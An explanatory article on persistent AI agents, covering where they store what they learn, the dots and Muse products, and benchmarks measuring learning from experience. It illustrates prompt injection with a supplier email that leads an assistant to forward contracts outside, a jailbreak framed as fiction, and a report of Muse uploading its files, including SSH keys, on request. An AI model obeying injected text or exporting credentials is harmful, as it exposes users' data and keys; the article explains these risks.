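# Persistent AI agents: continual learning, changing weights and the problem of prompt injection

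## What is a persistent agent, and where could it store what it learns?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, letting it call tools such as a web browser or an email account, read the results and decide on the next step. A persistent agent works in one setting for weeks or months and keeps some of what it learns from one session to the next. It does not have to run continuously. A coding assistant that someone opens twice a week is persistent if it still has the project's conventions from last month, while a monitoring program that runs every minute but starts blank each time is not.

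Developers have mostly built agents that start blank. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes the usual design as episodic: the agent receives a task, calls its tools, returns an answer and resets, losing whatever it learned. This wastes experience but makes the agent much easier to reason about. If today's request is clean and the agent has permission for the tools it calls, nothing from last month can interfere. A persistent agent gives up this protection for the chance to get better at its job.

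Most agents run on a model that stays the same after release. They save their experience only as text they can reread, which limits what they can learn. They also read email, documents and web pages written by strangers, some of whom want agents to follow their instructions instead of the user's. An agent that learns from what it reads could also learn from text these people wrote.

### Tokens, weights and the context window

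A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, while an unusual surname may take three or four. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. To write an email, the program running the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the process until the email is complete.

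The probabilities depend on the text and on the model's weights, which are the numbers inside the neural network. A large model has many billions of them. The model is a function p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ; θ), where the x's are tokens and θ stands for all the weights. Training begins with random weights and a very large body of text. At each position, the training program measures the error, or loss, as L = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls. The program then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it: θ ← θ − η∇L, where η is a small step size. Later rounds of training, on examples of good answers and on scored tasks, turn this text predictor into an assistant that follows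 instructions and refuses some of them.

When training ends, the developer saves a checkpoint (a copy of the current weights), tests it and releases it. After that, θ normally stays fixed. Millions of people can use the same weights at once, and their conversations do not change θ.

The x's do change. Besides its weights, a model can use only what is in its context window, a limited stretch of text measured in tokens. The model can adapt a good deal to this text. If the window contains three of a company's old invoices, the model will word the fourth in the same style, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. The improvement is lost when the invoices are no longer in the window.

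### The agent loop

Nothing described so far can send an email. For that the model needs a scaffold, the ordinary program around it that builds its context, runs its tools and stores its notes. The scaffold works through a short cycle:

1. It builds the context out of the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, the user's request and any notes from earlier sessions.
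2. It calls the model, which produces either a final answer or a request for a tool in a fixed format, such as a search of the inbox for the word "lease".
3. It runs the tool. The model has no access to the inbox itself and only writes the request.
4. It appends the result to the context.
5. It goes back to step 2, and stops when the model gives a final answer or the scaffold hits a limit on time or cost.

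An office assistant of this kind might work for months at a small company, reading email and shared files, sending messages, and writing itself notes. The company might also retrain it each night on logs of what it read and did that day. One Monday in January, the bookkeeper tells it that one client rejects any invoice without a purchase order number in the subject line. Whether the assistant remembers to include the number in March depends on where the correction was stored.

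Step 4 can also expose the assistant to attack. When the assistant opens an email, the scaffold puts the sender's words into the same window as the company's instructions, and the model receives both as one sequence of tokens. Prompt injection is an attack in which a model obeys text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction. For example, a supplier's email might contain a line telling any AI system that processes it to forward the latest contracts to an outside address, and the assistant forwards them. A jailbreak is input that a user writes to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, as when an employee gets the assistant to write malware by presenting the request as a scene from a novel. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but is usually the victim of a prompt injection.

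### What counts as continual learning

Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience during use, without serious loss of earlier abilities. People apply the phrase to anything from a file of notes to a network that retrains every few hours. An agent counts as a continual learner if it goes through persistent updates during deployment, meaning changes that it makes or receives while doing real work and that still affect it afterwards. How well it learns depends on how often the updates come, how efficiently it gains useful knowledge and skills from them, and whether they avoid catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material.

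The office assistant passes the test as soon as it keeps a notes file, but it could still be a poor learner. If it writes one note a week, most of what happens in the office goes unrecorded. A new human colleague would need to hear about the purchase order number once or twice, and an assistant that learns this only after forty rejected invoices is not much use to the client. If a month of nightly training on invoices ruins the assistant's letters in French, the company may well be worse off.

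An update fails to persist if it reverts, as when a new session starts with an empty context. This differs from forgetting, in which a later update overwrites an ability the agent already had. An update only needs to persist for as long as its purpose requires. If a context window could hold an entire three-month project, learning inside that window would be persistent enough for the project, even though no weights changed.

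People can learn on the job even though they have forgotten much of their school chemistry. Forgetting therefore seems best treated as a matter of degree, with an agent that forgets less being a better learner.

### Five places an update can live

The bookkeeper's correction could end up in the weights, the context window, a memory store, the scaffold or the tools.

The assistant could store the lesson in the model's weights, θ. Overnight, a training program runs through the day's logs and adjusts θ so that an invoice with the number in its subject line becomes more probable. The change lasts until somebody trains the model again or replaces it, and it takes up no room in the context. But the lesson consists of tiny adjustments to a great many numbers, and a person looking at them could not tell which client they concern, or whether they concern a client at all. To undo the change, the company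 has to restore an earlier checkpoint, which also erases everything else the assistant has learned since. An adapter makes this easier. It is a small set of extra trainable weights added to a frozen model, and removing it restores the original model, but also removes any good lessons stored in the adapter.

The context window, by contrast, stores the lesson as plain text. On Monday afternoon the bookkeeper's message is still there, so the assistant gets the next invoice right. Anyone with access to the logs can read the message, and opening a new session undoes its effect. The company can also lose the lesson by accident, when the session ends or the scaffold cuts older text to make room.

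A memory store holds notes, files or past records outside the model, and the scaffold reads them back into the context when they seem relevant. For example, the assistant might note that this client wants the purchase order number in the subject line. Programmers already use such notes with coding agents, which load a plain text file of project rules at the start of each session. A note stays until someone edits or deletes it, but it has no effect when the scaffold fails to fetch it. Usually any employee could read the file, but researchers have also built stores that keep a document as arrays of numbers precomputed for the model, which are about as hard to read as weights.

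Deleting a false note may no longer undo its effects once the agent consolidates its notes, that is, rewrites many past experiences into shorter general lessons or trains them into the weights. The note may by then have shaped a summary, which remains after the note is deleted. Ding and colleagues point out that consolidation can also drop the exact identifier or date that a later action needs, while leaving a summary that still scores well on tests of recall. An example of such a summary would be "This client is particular about invoices."

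The fourth place is the scaffold. A developer, or the agent itself if it has permission to edit its own program, could add a check that holds back any invoice to this client that lacks the number. The check applies every time, whatever the model writes. It lasts until someone changes the code, any programmer can read it, and a company that keeps old versions of its software can restore the previous version. A mistake in the check is serious because it can affect every invoice to this client.

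Finally, the assistant could write a small script that produces invoices in the right format and save it as a new tool. The script remains available until someone removes it, although it may stop working when the accounting software changes. People can read it like any other code, but they cannot easily predict when the model will call it. Choosing when to call it also gets harder for the model as the number of tools grows into the thousands. Removing the script prevents it from producing more invoices but does not change those already sent.

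An agent leaves behind more than lessons, including the messages it has sent. Ding and colleagues also count permissions, stored passwords, open tasks and the conditions that trigger an action as persistent state, and they hold that effects in the outside world should stay traceable to the record that authorised them. They worry that stored items gain authority over time. A saved login can keep granting access long after the user meant it to end, and a months-old summary can override fresh evidence merely because the search ranks it higher. For any stored item, they would therefore ask what permits it to influence an action, who may use it, whether anyone can revise it, where it came from, whether its effects are reversible, and whether it is evidence, a preference or a standing commitment. In the works they surveyed, they found much more effort going into collecting and retrieving state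 than into correcting or removing it.

### Dots and Muse

Two large companies began offering persistent agents to the general public in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse on 8 September for adults in the United States, who can message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* that it can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate for its user. OpenAI followed three weeks later with dots, which *Introducing dots* presents as "always-on agents built to handle everything". On 2 December it extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes the example of a dot that notices a recently bought television selling for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

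Both companies advertise agents that learn. In *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of its launch announcement, OpenAI promises an agent that keeps learning from feedback, but it describes only a memory store in detail. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, which was an existing model according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). A dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, and has its own computer, on which it can work between conversations. After some days of use, Voorhees (2026) found in *OpenAI’s Dots* that everything he and his dot had discussed was in one long thread, which the app's search did not cover.

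OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory has changed. In 2024 the model saved notes during conversations, generally because the user had told it to remember something, and the notes went stale. Since 2025 a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming has built a picture of the user from past chats. The 2026 version also revises entries as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. The process consolidates memories into text, which the user can review in a summary and correct.

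Meta's Muse also appears to keep what it learns in files. *Introducing Muse* describes an agent that learns from conversations and reflects on what matters to its user. Both the agent and the user's data are housed on a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer). In *I asked Meta’s Muse for its filesystem*, the developer James (2026) describes asking Muse to archive every file it could see and send the archive to a Google Drive account, which it did. The 6.8 gigabytes appeared to include memory files, agent logs, integration code and some SSH key files, which people use to log in to other computers. This is one person's account of one session. It is consistent with an agent that stores its experience in files, but it does not rule out that Meta also trains on what users do.

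Removing something these products have learned takes more than one step, even though it is stored only as text. OpenAI lets users mark an item in the memory summary with "Don't mention this again", but this only makes the item come up less often and leaves its source in place. Another option deletes the remembered information and turns memory off, but keeps past chats. If a user deletes a chat, the memory summary built from it can remain for 30 more days, Rojas (2026) reported in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation*.

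## How much do current agents learn from experience?

Companies that sell persistent agents promise that the agents improve with use. Researchers disagree about how much current models can improve this way and how much it matters if they cannot.

### The dispute over learning on the job

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a blog post calling language models' lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He saw it as a major obstacle to general intelligence and did not expect anyone to solve it within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast some months later. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an account of the dispute from early 2026, attributes much of a human worker's value to the ability to learn bit by bit, while a model with frozen weights can only check its notes. An AI office assistant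 might start out knowing more accountancy than the bookkeeper but still be unfamiliar with how the office works in its second year.

Two people at Anthropic expected continual learning to be solved soon. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that it was "not as difficult as it seems", and the researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the field was three to five big papers away from a solution.

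Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubt that so much depends on continual learning. Lambert called it a "nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle so attractive that it distracts researchers from what they need to do. He expects that scaling up present systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning without extra work. Mowshowitz held that models could transform the world even if they stayed near their current level and never learned continually. He has since become more alarmed about the pace of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) saw no clear bottleneck between current systems and AI that fully automates its own improvement.

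Some of this disagreement is about what counts as learning. Transformer reserves the word for changes to a model's weights. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, says a system should also collect its own training data from what it encounters, work out what problem it is solving, and absorb new information without overwriting the old. Lambert's forecast concerns only behaviour, so a model with a very long context could fulfil it with its weights unchanged.

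The LessWrong post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* takes the opposite view. Its author argues in the discussion below it that a longer context would not be enough, because a model drawing inferences from text is limited by the range of hypotheses available to it, and the true one may be far outside that range. If so, researchers should be able to test whether agents with a full record of their experience still do badly at things their training did not cover.

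### Why a high score is not evidence of learning

Most benchmarks start every task from a blank state, so they cannot detect learning from one task to the next. *PAST-Bench* (2026) points out that even when an agent carries experience between tasks, a single score mixes the effect of that experience with the effects of the base model's ability, the prompt and the rules for using tools.

An agent's score at one point in time doesn't show how much it has learned from experience. Suppose two AI office assistants each send 90 correct invoices out of 100 in March. The first also sent 90 in January, because its model could already do the task well. The second sent 60 in January and has since learned the clients' preferences, so only the second has improved. Comparing March with January isn't quite enough, though, because the March invoices may have been easier. A better test is to rerun the same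 model on the same March invoices, wiping its memory before each one. The difference between the two March scores is what the memory contributed.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, call this difference the gain. For problem number t it is gₜ = rₜ(stateful) − rₜ(stateless), where r is the reward, "stateful" means that the system keeps what it accumulated on earlier problems, and "stateless" means that it starts afresh. Whatever makes a problem easy or hard for a given model affects both terms and cancels out. To compare different kinds of task, they divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

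normalised gain = (average stateful reward − average stateless reward) / (maximum reward − average stateless reward)

If an assistant averages 60 points out of 100 without memory and 70 with it, memory has added 10 of a possible 40 points, or 25%. In a talk that AI Engineer summarised, Parth Asawa compared resetting a system between tasks to restarting your life every time you do something.

Without this control, even a large, realistic benchmark leaves the question open. The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) contains 120 tasks by more than 50 domain experts, each a series of five assignments from one job. In one task, the agent maintains an old version of an open-source processor core. It must work out what an upgrade would involve, diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fix, check the core's security and write up the known bugs for customers. The agent must satisfy every item on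 a checklist, 27 on average, before moving to the next assignment. Agents keep their notes and skills from one task to the next.

The best of 17 configurations, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, cleared 42.17% of the 600 levels with one attempt at each, and 47.67% when it got feedback after a failure and a second attempt. With the second attempt, it passed the first level of 103 ladders, the second level of 68, the third of 47, the fourth of 40 and the fifth of 28. These counts cannot rise from one level to the next, because a failure at one level also fails all the levels above it. Among the ladders still open, the agent passed 66% at the second level, 69% at the third, 85% at the fourth and 70% at the fifth. These rates don't show whether it was learning, since later levels are harder and the ladders that stay open are probably the easier ones. *Continual Learning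 Exam* notes that measuring the contribution of retained knowledge would take a separate comparison, with the agent's stored knowledge reset before each task. The exam's scores are good evidence of how well agents do long professional assignments, but a strong model could achieve them without learning anything along the way.

### Six domains, with and without accumulated state

Continual Learning Bench, which appeared in June 2026, does include the control. Its public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, lists 301 problems in six sequences, which cover software engineering, database queries, disease outbreaks, radio monitoring, sales forecasting and poker.

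Each sequence has a hidden structure that an agent can discover on early problems and use on later ones. In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about a collection of Amazon product reviews. The tables and columns have cryptic names, and prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns a new format, so part of what the agent has learned becomes false. In the radio task, the agent reads 90 scans of a frequency band and maps the channels in use. Transmitters can fall silent for long periods, so an agent that sees only the current scan will miss some of them. Two or three experts reviewed each task to confirm that it was realistic and that experience ought to help.

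Asawa and colleagues tested five models with several ways of keeping experience. The simplest leaves the whole history in the context window. With a notepad, the model keeps its own structured notes. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and fetches the ten most relevant at each step. ACE keeps a playbook that it updates after every problem. The commercial coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex automatically shorten long conversations.

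| How the system kept experience | Model | Gain (%) | Reward (%) | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 22.3 ± 4.1 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 19.0 ± 7.1 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 15.1 ± 6.4 | $18.3 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 10.2 ± 4.4 | $49.6 |
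| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 3.5 ± 5.7 | $31.5 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 8.0 ± 4.7 | $7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 6.6 | $27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 ± 3.0 | −0.2 ± 3.4 | $13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 4.6 ± 2.7 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 8.0 ± 3.3 | $14.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | −5.6 ± 4.1 | $15.2 |

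The gain column compares each system with itself, while the reward column compares every system with GPT-5.4 working without memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro could therefore learn something and still have a negative reward.

All twelve systems gained from experience on average, but the best one, Sonnet 4.6 with its full history, captured only about a quarter of the available improvement. Its learning was concentrated in a few domains. Memory clearly helped it in sales forecasting and radio monitoring. In the database task, memory mainly prevented failures, since the reward often fell to zero without it. In software, poker and disease outbreaks, its results with and without memory were nearly the same throughout. The experts had judged the structure in the outbreak task learnable, but none of the systems found it, and spurious correlations seem to have misled them.

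Asawa and colleagues also found that accumulated state often hurt performance. Memory modules produced false generalisations and retained outdated information, and agents held on to early mistakes even after feedback contradicted them. The averages in the table are still positive because gains on some problems outweighed losses on others. An office assistant could save an hour a week overall and still send one client's invoices to an outdated address.

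The paper concludes that keeping the plain history works better than dedicated memory systems, but its table supports this more strongly for some systems than others. With GPT-5.4, the notepad and ACE gained less than half as much as the plain history did, but Mem0 matched it at the same cost. The sequences are also fairly short, at tens of problems each, which favours a method that keeps everything until the context is full.

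### Faster starts, similar results

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on machine learning research, using five agents, some with newer models. Each agent works through a sequence of three to five related problems, such as forecasting traffic from sensor data. It typically has 30 minutes to build the best solution it can for each problem, and is then scored on data it has not seen. A persistent agent keeps its session, files and code from one problem to the next, while its counterpart starts each problem in a clean workspace.

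Qin and colleagues measured how quickly agents found good solutions using U = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ r*(t) dt, where B is the time allowed and r*(t) is the score of the best solution submitted by time t. U is high when good solutions come early. Persistence raised U for all five agents. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.4 gained only 3.0 points, GPT-5.6-Sol gained 6.1 and Claude Opus 5 gained 7.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20.9 and Kimi K3 gained 21.3.

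The persistent agents led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through the allotted time, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline. Sonnet 4.6 finished 7.6 points better with its experience than without it. The other four agents finished within a point of their scores without experience. Two of them, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, had done best from a clean start and finished slightly worse with experience. Most comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, so differences this small mean little. The early lead came mostly from reaching a first working solution sooner, which saved Kimi K3 9.2 minutes, and for some agents from a better first attempt. Qin and colleagues found no general improvement in how well the agents searched after that first solution, so experience may be useful for saving time, but it did not generally make the agents better researchers.

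A further experiment tested what had carried over. Each problem now began in a new session, and the only link to the past was a set of cards on which the agent had summarised its earlier experiments. Some runs received cards from the same sequence, some received cards from an unrelated one, and some received none. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, relevant and irrelevant cards improved the final result by similar amounts. So a gain over the stateless baseline shows that the stored material helped, but another control is needed to show that the agent used the lesson in it.

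### Learning rules that training could not supply

For *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote twenty text games with unfamiliar rules, some of which contradict common sense. In one game, players get promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, and working hard does not help. The agent sees a goal and a list of permitted actions, plays the game five or ten times, and receives a score after each attempt. The benchmark measures learning gain, which is the average score on the last few attempts minus the average on the first few.

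When the scaffold put complete records of earlier attempts into the context, Kimi K3 gained 16.9 points and Claude Opus 5 gained 11.4. Without memory between attempts, Kimi K3 gained 0.3 points and Opus 5 lost 5.1, so the gains did not come from the games becoming easier. Models with fixed weights can therefore use text in their context to learn rules that their training would have led them to reject. The objection from LessWrong may still hold, because a rule about stolen lunches is easy to state once somebody has thought of it, and learning a whole new field may be different.

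Li and colleagues also compared eleven models in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold in which the agent can write files and run programs. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 61.0, and gained 23.0 points. Qwen 3.8 Max averaged 51.1 but gained 25.2. GPT-6 Astra, the model on which OpenAI launched its dots, gained 23.8, and the much smaller GPT-5 Mini gained 9.2. Opus 5 gained more in Claude Code (27.1 points) than in OpenCode (21.3).

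Between 21 and 30 college students played each game. The best student on each reached a peak score of 84.3 on average, against 81.8 for the best agent. This comparison favors people, since it uses only the top player on each game, and those same players averaged only 53.5 over all their attempts. Recovery from failure is more informative. After a worse attempt, the top three students reached a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. Agents also repeated themselves more. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, Opus 5 concluded after several failures that more valuable gems were impossible and kept making the ones it knew.

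In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts while the rule stays the same. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per attempt when everything stayed fixed, but by only 2.23 when the surface details changed. Opus 5's improvement per attempt fell much less, from 4.10 to 3.51, and Qwen 3.8 Max's did not fall. Agents that transferred poorly sometimes remembered which menu position had worked without working out why, and kept choosing it after the menu had changed.

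*AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests for transfer between problems that share only a method. In its puzzle test, an agent has twenty questions to uncover the explanation behind a strange story. It tries some stories without practice, then tries them again after six other stories and their solutions, so it can carry over only skill at asking questions. The highest-scoring model was again not the one that improved most. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest after practice, with 44.42 points out of 100, only 2.80 more than without it. Qwen 3.6 Plus rose from 24.49 to 37.06, the only one of five gains that was clearly different from zero.

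A second test varies the feedback an agent gets after attempting a computational problem. The agent sees either the correct answer alone or the answer with an explanation and working code, then faces a new problem that needs the same computation. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the new problems after seeing the explanation and code, and 6% after seeing only the answer. GPT-5.4 solved 78% and 34%, respectively. Both models could reuse a method they were given far more often than they could work one out from an answer. Much office feedback gives only a result, such as a rejected invoice with no explanation.

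In the third test, agents ran a simulated vending business for a year. In a version without incidents such as machine faults, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro finished $495 ahead, but its cumulative profit averaged −$10 over the year because it spent most of that time recovering from early losses.

Recalling a fact is also easier than using it at the right moment. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, which draws its questions from news events, changes to open-source software and the changing histories of individual users. A system has to acquire a new fact, drop the old belief it replaces, follow indirect references to the new fact, combine it with older knowledge, bring it up when a request only implies that it is relevant, and recognise what it still does not know. The office assistant, for example, has to bring up what it learned about purchase orders when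 someone asks it to bill the client from January without mentioning them. Systems that look information up and systems that train it into their weights both showed systematic failures on ImprintBench.

The other five benchmarks report results only for models with fixed weights, so they don't show how much more an agent could learn if its weights changed. The laboratories may also have better methods that they haven't released. But none of the public systems tested on the six benchmarks came close to the satisfying solution that Douglas predicted for 2026.

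### What a 27-hour task shows

These modest gains come from a period when the models themselves were improving very fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their progress using the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task typically takes a human with the relevant skills. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached up to about 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's largely software tasks, the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model may finish a task much sooner than a person would.

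A person doing 27 hours of skilled work learns a good deal, such as how the code is organised and which approaches lead nowhere. A model that completes the same task has to learn much of this too, but its weights stay fixed, so it keeps what it learns in its context and working files. This supports Lambert and Mowshowitz's view that models can do a great deal of valuable work without carrying anything over to the next task.

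But METR measures success on one task at a time. Suppose an agent with a 27-hour horizon did a similar job for the same company every week for a year. It could be no better in December than in January and still have the same time horizon. A human employee would probably need far less than 27 hours for the tenth such job. The horizon has been rising because developers keep releasing better models, not because agents improve through their own work.

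Longer horizons could still make learning across tasks less necessary. If the doubling continued at the same rate, models' horizons would reach 520 hours, or about three months of full-time work, in a little over 15 months. Many projects would then be short enough for an agent to treat each one as a single task.

That extrapolation assumes that progress on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, which tends to involve other people and goals that can't be scored automatically. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations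 useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The gap may be very large in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's results with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The problem Patel described could explain part of this gap, since real work depends on knowledge of the company that a new arrival lacks. Vague goals and slow feedback would also produce a gap, and Naam's ratios do not separate these causes. To separate them, researchers would have to give agents a long series of real tasks from one workplace, then repeat the series with the agents' memory wiped before each task.

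## How far can context and written notes replace learning?

An agent with fixed weights remembers in four steps. Its scaffold first keeps everything in the context window. When the window fills, the model summarises the older text and the scaffold drops the original. The agent also writes to its memory store, saving notes, or skill files that explain how to do a certain kind of task. In a later session, the agent or its scaffold searches the store for whatever looks relevant.

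The agent can lose information at every step. Suppose the office assistant spends a week settling a complaint from a client, who accepts a 10% discount on one late order. While the whole exchange is in the context window, the model has every detail but may overlook one line among thousands. A summary might keep the discount but leave out that it applied to a single order. On Friday the assistant might turn the summary into a note that clients who complain get 10% off. If another order is delayed in June, a search for "late delivery" may not find this note, since it contains neither word. In this case, missing the note would keep the assistant from offering a discount based on a mistaken rule.

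### What a long context costs

Language models are transformers, networks that look back over all the earlier tokens to compute the next one. In each layer, the network computes two lists of numbers for every token: a key, which determines how much weight later tokens give it, and a value, which is the information they receive from it. Recomputing these lists for the whole text at every step would be very slow, so the program that runs the model keeps them in memory. They take up

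memory = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for one key and one value. A layer computes several such pairs in parallel, in units called heads. The head size is how many numbers each key or value contains.

A model with 60 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 245,760 bytes of memory, or about 0.25 MB, for each token in its context. A million tokens need about 246 GB. Saved as plain text, the same tokens would take up about 4 MB. If the office assistant reads 50,000 tokens of email and documents a day, it fills a million-token window in four working weeks. Keeping a year of 250 working days in context would take about 3 TB of fast memory for one small company. Storing each number in one byte instead of two halves the memory needed, but in a standard transformer it still grows with every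 token.

A provider can load a model's weights once and use them to serve many people, but each conversation needs its own keys and values. Some providers pass this cost on by charging more for long prompts. In March 2026 the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that OpenAI charged more for GPT-5.4 prompts above 272,000 tokens, and Google for Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts above 200,000. Anthropic had just dropped its long-prompt surcharge for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

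### Finding things in a long context

A large context window is useful only if the model can use what is in it. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models, the newest from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as the input got longer, even on simple tasks. Researchers have since called this decline "context rot".

The newest models have nearly solved one common test of retrieval from long texts. The test hides eight very similar items in a text, such as eight poems on the same topic, and asks for a particular one (CodingFleet, 2026). In March, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compared three models with advertised windows of a million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5% at a million tokens, while GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens. In the same range, GPT-5.5 reached 74.0% (The Decoder), and in September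 GPT-6 Astra reached 96.3% (Willison).

Models find an item in a long text more easily than they reason over the whole text. GPT-5.5 scored only 45.4% at a million tokens on Graphwalks, which tests whether a model can trace connections through a network described in the text, up from 9.4% for GPT-5.4. Older models also make things up more often as the text gets longer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models, mostly open-weight ones, at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and every one did worse with the longer text. GLM 4.5 Air invented answers about things not in the documents 3.37% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 12.43% of the time at 128,000.

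Length may not be the main cause of errors in long texts. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), five small open models had to find a fact in texts of varying length. When the surrounding text was neutral filler, four of the five answered correctly at least 97% of the time, and one of these stayed that accurate in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. Adding a single statement that gave a rival answer multiplied errors by 9 to 110. Across 126,473 trials, the model's attention to the right statement explained 35 to 58% of the variation in errors, while length explained 2 to 8%.

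These models had at most 3 billion parameters, so the numbers may not carry over to large ones. GPT-6 Astra did well on a test that consists mostly of rivals. But the small models' result is worrying for a persistent agent, because its history is full of facts that used to be true. If a client has moved twice, the assistant's context contains three addresses, two of them out of date.

### Summarising when the window is full

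Dropping text can help an agent as well as harm it. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four large open-weight models questions that can take dozens of web searches to answer. The models often stopped long before their context was full. On one of the three benchmarks, GLM-4.7 gave up or gave an explicitly uncertain wrong answer in 58.2% of attempts, even on questions it usually got right. This became more common as failed searches accumulated in the context, and telling the model to keep going only lowered the rate to 57.8%.

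Shortening the context worked much better. Across the three benchmarks, GLM-4.7's accuracy rose from 51.8% to 60.4% when it summarised its history each time the text reached a set length. Qwen3.5's rose from 54.4% to 64.9% when it handed parts of the search to helper agents that returned only a summary. Even the crudest method, which deletes all search results except the latest, raised both models' accuracy to about 60%. Part of the gain came because the agents typically made far more tool calls once the evidence of their failures was no longer in the context.

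An agent looking for a fact on the web can safely forget a page because it can open the page again, but the office assistant has no way to repeat last week's conversation with the client. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites work by Zahn and Chana in which summarising lost 60% of the facts in the context and silently dropped rules about how the agent should behave. Losing a rule that contracts must never leave the company would matter more than losing a client's address.

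### What happens to notes after many revisions

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that an agent's notes often get worse as it updates them, even though notes should be safer than a hurried summary because the agent can take its time over them and improve them as it learns more.

They had models write lessons from records of past tasks, store them as text and revise them as more records arrived. The tasks included simulated housework, science experiments, online shopping and a stream of ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. To rule out poor records as the cause of any failure, they used records of tasks the agent had already solved, or supplied correct solutions. They tried four published methods of writing lessons, and compared updating the lessons in small batches, as a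 deployed agent would have to, with writing them from all the records at once.

In the online shop, WebShop, the agent succeeded on 64% of 50 new tasks when its notes drew on 8 examples. When they drew on 128 examples, it succeeded on 20%, the same as with no notes.

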